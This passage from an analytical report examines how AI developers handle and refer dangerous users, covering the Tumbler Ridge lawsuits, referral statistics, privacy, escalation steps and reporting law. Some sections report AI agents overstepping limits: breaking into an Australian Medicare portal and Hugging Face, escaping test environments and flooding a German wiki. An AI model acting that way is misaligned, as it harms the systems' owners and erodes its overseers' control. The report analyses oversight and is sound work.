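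Doe's lawyers rely mainly on another rule, which forbids exposing others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. They say OpenAI helped create the danger by designing a chatbot that encouraged the man's delusions and by restoring his access. The Tumbler Ridge victims accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter as well as failing to report her. These claims don't depend on treating a chatbot as a therapist, but the plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT's answers or OpenAI's decisions contributed to the harm.

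In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has used the related defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge because people had reviewed the account, although they may still not have known of a plan. A court could also ask what a reasonably careful developer would have reviewed, so that developers don't benefit from reviewing fewer accounts.

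British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province accuses company leaders of rejecting their own reviewers' advice to tell the RCMP. By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The company argued that Canadian courts should hear the cases because the shooting involved local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general replied that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

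### What more than 200 referrals can show

After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. This is evidence that the company now uses its power to refer people, but not that it refers the right ones.

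Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 users in a quarter are planning serious violence. A developer refers 20 people, ten of whom are dangerous. It then loosens its criteria and refers 200.

| | Dangerous people referred | Innocent people referred | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old criteria, 20 referrals | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| New criteria that work well, 200 referrals | 35 | 165 | 5 |
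| New criteria that work badly, 200 referrals | 12 | 188 | 28 |

For each additional dangerous person it finds, the developer reports about six more innocent people if the new criteria work well and 89 if they work badly. The headline number of referrals is the same in both cases. Referrals could also rise because of more users, better software or a public scandal that makes reviewers nervous.

To tell these possibilities apart, the developer would need to learn what police found and re-examine a sample of the cases it decided not to refer. Police may be unable to share details of an investigation, but they could report whether a referral was useful. This feedback would still be incomplete, because a visit that prevents an attack can look afterwards like a visit to someone harmless.

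Referrals to police need to be timely as well as accurate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. A count of referrals doesn't measure how many arrived in time, because it includes those that reach police after the danger has passed.

### Privacy and false alarms

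Some critics want the law to force developers to report threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only people who profit from the product examine its safety systems. The legal duty on banks shows one risk of mandatory reporting, which is that a company that fears punishment only for failing to report may report almost everyone.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), a discussion with the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, calls automatic reporting of violent conversations more complicated than it sounds. Many people who write about violence are frightened or angry rather than dangerous. A police visit can humiliate an innocent person, or become dangerous if that person is in a mental health crisis. In some countries, reporting a political threat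 could put a dissident in prison.

Reporting users to the police could also discourage people from asking for help. William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts if therapists had to reveal them, and that more violence might follow. Similarly, if chatbot users expect a visit from the police after admitting to violent fantasies, fewer may admit to them and see the advice to get professional help. But a chatbot is a weaker protection than a therapist, and Van Rootselaar reportedly received that advice more than 500 times.

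These objections are strongest against automatic reports of anything violent and much weaker against a referral that a trained person makes after reading the whole account. In *Doe*, OpenAI could have taken the even less intrusive step of closing the man's account and answering the woman who had asked for help, without giving his chats to anyone.

### Would a referral have prevented the shooting?

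British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but police would have had to find out who owned the account, take the warning seriously, have legal grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference eight months later.

Suppose police had an 80% chance of finding her, a 40% chance of then taking some protective step, such as removing guns or arranging treatment, and a 50% chance that the step would still work in February. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 16% chance of preventing the attack. If OpenAI had known how dangerous she was, a roughly one-in-six chance of saving eight people would easily have justified a phone call.

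OpenAI did not know whether Van Rootselaar would carry out an attack, so the calculation has to include everyone else it would have referred on similar evidence. If one in 50 of these people would otherwise carry out an attack, police would need about 310 referrals to prevent one. At ten hours per referral, that is less than two years of work for one officer. If the share is one in 5,000, police would need about 31,000 referrals, or more than 150 years of an officer's time. The case for referring Van Rootselaar in June 2025 therefore depends on how unusual her chats were, which would be easier to judge with the complete logs.

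Whether a referral would have helped also depends on what the police already knew. Suppose the chats alone justified a 2% chance that a user would attack someone, and the police separately held a type of record 20 times as common among future attackers as among other users. Together, the two would raise the probability to about 29%. A referral could then have mattered a great deal, even though OpenAI's evidence was weak by itself. But if the police already had strong reasons for concern and could not act on them, another warning might have changed little.

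MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court that police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia. This argument helps OpenAI by spreading responsibility, but it also reasonably describes where the missing facts are. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the events before the shooting, including the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

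The other cases are reasons to be cautious about what a warning can achieve. In *Tarasoff*, police received the warning, questioned the right man and believed his promise. In *Doe*, the man went free even after police arrested him and a court committed him to a mental health facility. A referral gives the authorities a chance to intervene, but they can miss it in any of the ways that companies do.

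## What escalation process does this evidence support for AI developers?

An AI developer could use ten steps to keep a serious flag from stalling. A flag counts as serious if it suggests a danger to people, large-scale theft or an organised network, since software can handle most other flags. No company has tested the whole sequence, so the evidence for it comes from cases where a step was missing or a similar step worked.

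| Step | Case that supports it | Main cost | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the flag one named owner and a deadline | JPMorgan staff told one another about their doubts over Madoff, and nobody examined his account | Staff on duty at night and at weekends | Deadlines reward closing cases quickly |
| 2. Limit the account while the evidence is uncertain | Meta let flagged ads from its largest Chinese partners run until somebody reviewed them | Honest customers lose work | The limit alerts an abuser |
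| 3. Check a fact with a source that the suspect doesn't control | The SEC never compared Madoff's claims with the share depository's records | Hours or days per case | The inquiry can embarrass an innocent customer |
| 4. Search for linked accounts | OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account | Storing more data about users | Innocent people share cards and internet addresses |
| 5. Let someone without revenue targets decide | Meta capped the revenue that its vetting team could cost the company | Lost fees | Someone who loses nothing by banning may ban too freely |
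| 6. Write down why a case was closed or not referred | OpenAI and its critics dispute who decided against a referral in 2025 | A few minutes per case | Lawyers can use the record in court |
| 7. Give appeals and staff dissent a second reviewer | OpenAI reportedly restored the account in *Doe* a day after rejecting the appeal | Some cases take twice the work | A reviewer with the same file and rules may repeat the error |
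| 8. Share evidence with other companies | The coalition against 3ve stopped a fraud that no member could stop alone | Legal checks | One company's mistake can spread |
| 9. Refer the case to somebody able to act | Australia's government learned of an OpenAI break-in three months late | Preparing a usable report | Police may get too many reports |
| 10. Audit a sample of closed cases | Michigan reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed | Repeated reviews | The company must keep private conversations for longer |

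Deadlines should depend on the possible harm. A developer might allow an hour for an apparently immediate threat to life, a day for a fraud in progress and a week for most other serious flags. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees. When time runs out, the case should pass to a more senior person, so that staff don't close cases just to meet a deadline. The case's owner could extend the deadline once by recording what evidence is missing and whom they have asked for it.

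OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes some of these stages for AI safety incidents. The company receives warnings from software, employees, users, regulators and the press, rates their severity, investigates, and considers whether to notify anyone outside the company. The published framework refers to legal reporting deadlines but sets no deadlines for the earlier stages. OpenAI's internal response plan may be more specific.

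### A fraud network that claims to be doing research

Suppose a developer's software flags 60 accounts used to write thousands of text messages impersonating one bank. The users have also asked for code that sends the messages automatically and rewords any that a phone company blocks. Fraudsters would want this, but so would a security firm testing which of a client's employees fall for fake messages.

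In this invented example, fraudsters run 40 of every 100 such networks. The developer limits risky functions when the chance of fraud exceeds 20%, suspends accounts above 50% and bans them above 95%.

| Day | New evidence | Likelihood ratio for fraud | Chance of fraud | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The flag | Already counted | 40% | Name an owner and block further messages in the bank's name |
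| Monday afternoon | The accounts share three payment cards | 2 | 57% | Suspend all 60 for a week |
| Tuesday | The account owner says it is authorised security research | 1 | 57% | Ask which bank employee authorised it |
| Thursday, if the bank confirms the test | Independent support for the claim | About 1/42 | 3% | Restore the accounts for the work the bank authorised |
| Thursday, if the bank denies it | Independent evidence against the claim | About 23 | 97% | Ban the accounts and warn the bank |
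| Thursday, if the bank hasn't answered | A failed check | About 2.3 | 76% | Keep the suspension and look for other evidence |

The shared cards are fairly weak evidence because a security firm would also pay for its accounts with company cards. The owner's explanation is an unsupported denial, so it adds nothing. The bank's answer decides the case, but only if the reviewer finds the bank's phone number independently, because the number in the owner's email might belong to an accomplice.

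The bank can mistakenly deny that a security test is real, because companies sometimes keep these tests secret from most of their staff, so the reviewer should speak to the head of security. Even after a denial, there is a 3% chance that the network is honest, so an appeal reviewer should be willing to look at a signed contract and call the bank again.

If the bank never answers, the reviewer can find out who received the messages, since a test goes to employees and a fraud usually goes to customers. If a phone company confirms that customers received them, and this is 50 times as likely with a fraudulent network as with a genuine one, the chance of fraud rises from 76% to 99%. If nothing new turns up within the week, the developer could restore ordinary use but continue to block messages in the bank's name. This protects the bank's customers and disrupts a genuine security firm much less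 than another week's suspension would.

The inquiry might take 16 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $1,200. If it would stop a fraudulent network from stealing $30,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 4%. But the developer pays the $1,200, receives none of the $30,000, and loses the network's subscription fees.

### Who decides, and who can object?

For that reason, neither the person who decides on bans and referrals nor that person's manager should have revenue targets. The company should judge them on both wrongful bans and missed abuse.

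At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation could appoint such a person. According to the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), the foundation kept full control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured. A board cannot read case files every day, but it could hear the cases on which staff and managers disagree.

Since September 2026, OpenAI employees have been able to appeal to senior leaders when their managers overrule them on disclosing an incident. This helps when a middle manager blocks disclosure. It would have helped less with Tumbler Ridge if, as the press reported, company leaders decided against a referral. Dissent should go to somebody outside the chain of command that rejected the recommendation.

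OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and can escalate it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. This process may suit a scientific disagreement in which nobody has broken a rule, but a dispute about a dangerous user needs an answer within hours or days.

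Staff will use such a channel only if they think it is safe. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

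OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate an attack by its AI agents, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

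OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But even a justified dismissal can discourage dissent if colleagues don't know what the person did wrong. The three said they feared this had already happened.

A developer could reduce the problem by writing down what employees may tell each outside evaluator. It could also require an independent reviewer to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The best objection is that an employee who had leaked secrets could raise a concern just to gain protection. The company could still cut off that person's access to sensitive files immediately, while the reviewer decides on the dismissal.

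The law protects only some dissent. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's AI safety rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

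OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to public authorities more generally. Neither the policy's section on outside reports nor SB 53 mentions nonprofits such as METR. SB 53 also may not protect an investigator who wants to report one violent user, because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's older whistleblower law may still protect some of these employees.

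Two months before the dismissals became public, 15 state attorneys general sent a letter demanding that no OpenAI employee suffer for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

### Three months to tell Australia

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Its task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Although OpenAI's own system failed, rather than a customer misusing it, the incident is a good test of how the company notifies outsiders. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

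| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 4 |
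| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 4 |

The first delay was a failure of detection. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The agency learned of it by email 29 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the prime minister later said that nobody believed it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But until the email arrived, the agency could not check this for itself or fix a flaw that somebody else might use.

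OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. This fits OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, under which the company generally follows the recipient's reporting procedure. That is sensible when a researcher has noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one, so the company should also have telephoned the agency's head of security and the national cybersecurity authorities. JPMorgan's unanswered phone call about Madoff failed in a similar way. A developer should treat a referral as complete only when somebody able to act has confirmed receiving it.

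On 16 September, OpenAI announced deadlines for telling the public about such incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the deadline is six business days when a case is ready to disclose and 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August. However, complex cases involving other organisations generally go on a slower track, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. Fried and Sabin give no fixed limit for that track.

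A victim also needs to know about a break-in before the public, so that it can fix the flaw before others learn of it. A separate deadline for notifying the victim, 24 hours after the developer recognises the break-in, would allow for this. Notice this early would be incomplete and might occasionally be wrong, but OpenAI could have sent the name of the portal, the date and the method first, and the rest later.

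Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose which incidents the public hears about. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The other cases may have been minor, which an independent auditor with the full list could check.

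The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A developer therefore needs to escalate warnings about its own models as well as its users.

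### What the law requires

Most of the new AI laws concern dangerous failures of models. Older laws do more to cover ordinary users who plan crimes.

| Rule | What a developer must or may do | Does it cover misuse by users? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Only in extreme cases |
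| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Must report the same kinds of incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Only in extreme cases |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act and its code of practice | Must report serious incidents involving the most powerful models to EU and national authorities | Possibly, if the model contributed to serious harm |
| Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act | A hosting service must promptly tell police about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes |
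| US Stored Communications Act | May give the authorities a user's messages in a life-threatening emergency | Yes, but it imposes no duty to report |
| OpenAI's commitments to Canada | Voluntary referrals and a direct contact for police | Yes |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include only injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Medicare breach probably falls outside the definition because nobody was hurt, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The Tumbler Ridge attack almost certainly does too, because a user carried it out and the number of victims was far below the law's threshold.

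A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. New York's law allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations but does not protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune (2026) reports a two-day limit for the most severe incidents. The reports go to authorities rather than the public. Some misbehaviour fits none of these categories, as when OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with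 their own messages. OpenAI did report that incident, though the European Commission would not say when it received the report.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is closer to what a developer needs for handling dangerous users, because it covers crimes that are likely to happen, even if they are not imminent. But it applies to companies that store information for their users, such as social networks. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably does this too, though less clearly.

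It is uncertain how far the Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to chatbots. Where it does, a provider that believes in good faith that somebody faces death or serious injury can give the relevant messages to the authorities without a court order. This exception would not cover the bank fraud in the invented example. The developer could still warn the bank and give it technical account records, because the Act mainly limits sharing such records with governments, though other privacy laws might restrict this.

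Congress could replace some of these rules. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act but wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on the same risks (OpenAI, 2026, *public policy agenda*). If Congress overrode SB 53 without requiring incident reports itself, governments would learn less than they do now.

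### Warning other developers

A banned fraudster can open an account with another AI company within minutes. Developers can warn competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. That agreement is well suited to sharing a new way around a model's safeguards, but it less clearly covers a list of accounts used to write fake bank messages, because the fraud is an ordinary crime and many of the companies that need the warning are banks and phone networks.

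In the invented case, the developer could share the text of the messages, the web addresses in them and the times of activity. Another developer could search its own records for these without learning anything about innocent customers. The warning should also state which facts the first developer observed itself.

Developers should be more cautious about sharing the names of possibly violent people. Van Rootselaar reportedly told ChatGPT that she would switch to another AI model, so a warning to competitors might have kept her under observation. But a shared list would also put people under observation for writing a violent story or having a bad week. Developers should share a name only when there is a specific danger to life, and should tell police at the same time. Each entry should expire unless somebody renews it based on new evidence.

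### When should a developer call the police?

OpenAI reserves police referrals for risks it considers credible and imminent. In the company's February letter to Canada, O'Leary also offered to help bring companies and local groups together to develop best practices for referrals, including for young users. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct contact, which would at least keep warnings from waiting in a public inbox.

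People disagree about how much discretion companies should have over reporting threats. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants a legal duty to report them, while privacy advocates such as Signal's president warn against automatic reports. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports reporting of safety incidents and more usable reports of child abuse, but does not propose a duty to report violent users.

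These positions conflict less if the developer decides whether to refer a user separately from how quickly to do it. A trained person who has read the whole account should refer a user when there is a specific and credible danger of death or serious injury, even if an attack may be months away. Imminence should determine only whether the developer makes an emergency call or sends a detailed written report. Violent language without such a danger should not lead to a referral, and neither should a software flag that nobody has reviewed.

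The best objection is that staff must still judge what counts as "specific and credible", and frightened staff may apply the standard too loosely after every tragedy. If they record their reasons, later audits would show whether they do. The referral should also separate the user's own words from the reviewer's interpretation and include any innocent explanation the reviewer couldn't rule out. This takes longer to write, but it may keep officers from mistaking a novelist's draft for a confession.

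Police are not always the right recipient of a warning. In the bank example, the bank can warn its customers within an hour, and the company hosting a fake website can take it down. Police can investigate the people behind it afterwards. Where a government punishes dissent, a developer should not report political speech to its police.

### Auditing the closed cases

Suppose a developer closes 10,000 serious flags in a year without further action. It reviews a random 300 of them again, at $20 each, and finds three wrong decisions. From this $6,000 audit, the developer can estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be between about 20 and 290.

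A random sample is good for finding common mistakes but can easily miss rare and dangerous ones. If ten of the 10,000 closed cases involve people planning serious violence, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. The auditors should therefore also re-read every case in which an investigator recommended a referral and was overruled. When the developer changes its criteria, it should also apply the new ones to recent bans.

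The second reviewers should not know the first decision, because people tend to agree with a colleague's answer. The developer can also test these reviewers by mixing in a few disguised old cases whose outcomes it knows.

Auditors need the original conversations. The developer could limit the privacy risk by keeping only conversations from accounts with a serious flag, restricting who can open them and deleting them after a year. It should tell users that it keeps them and finish the audit well before the deletion date.
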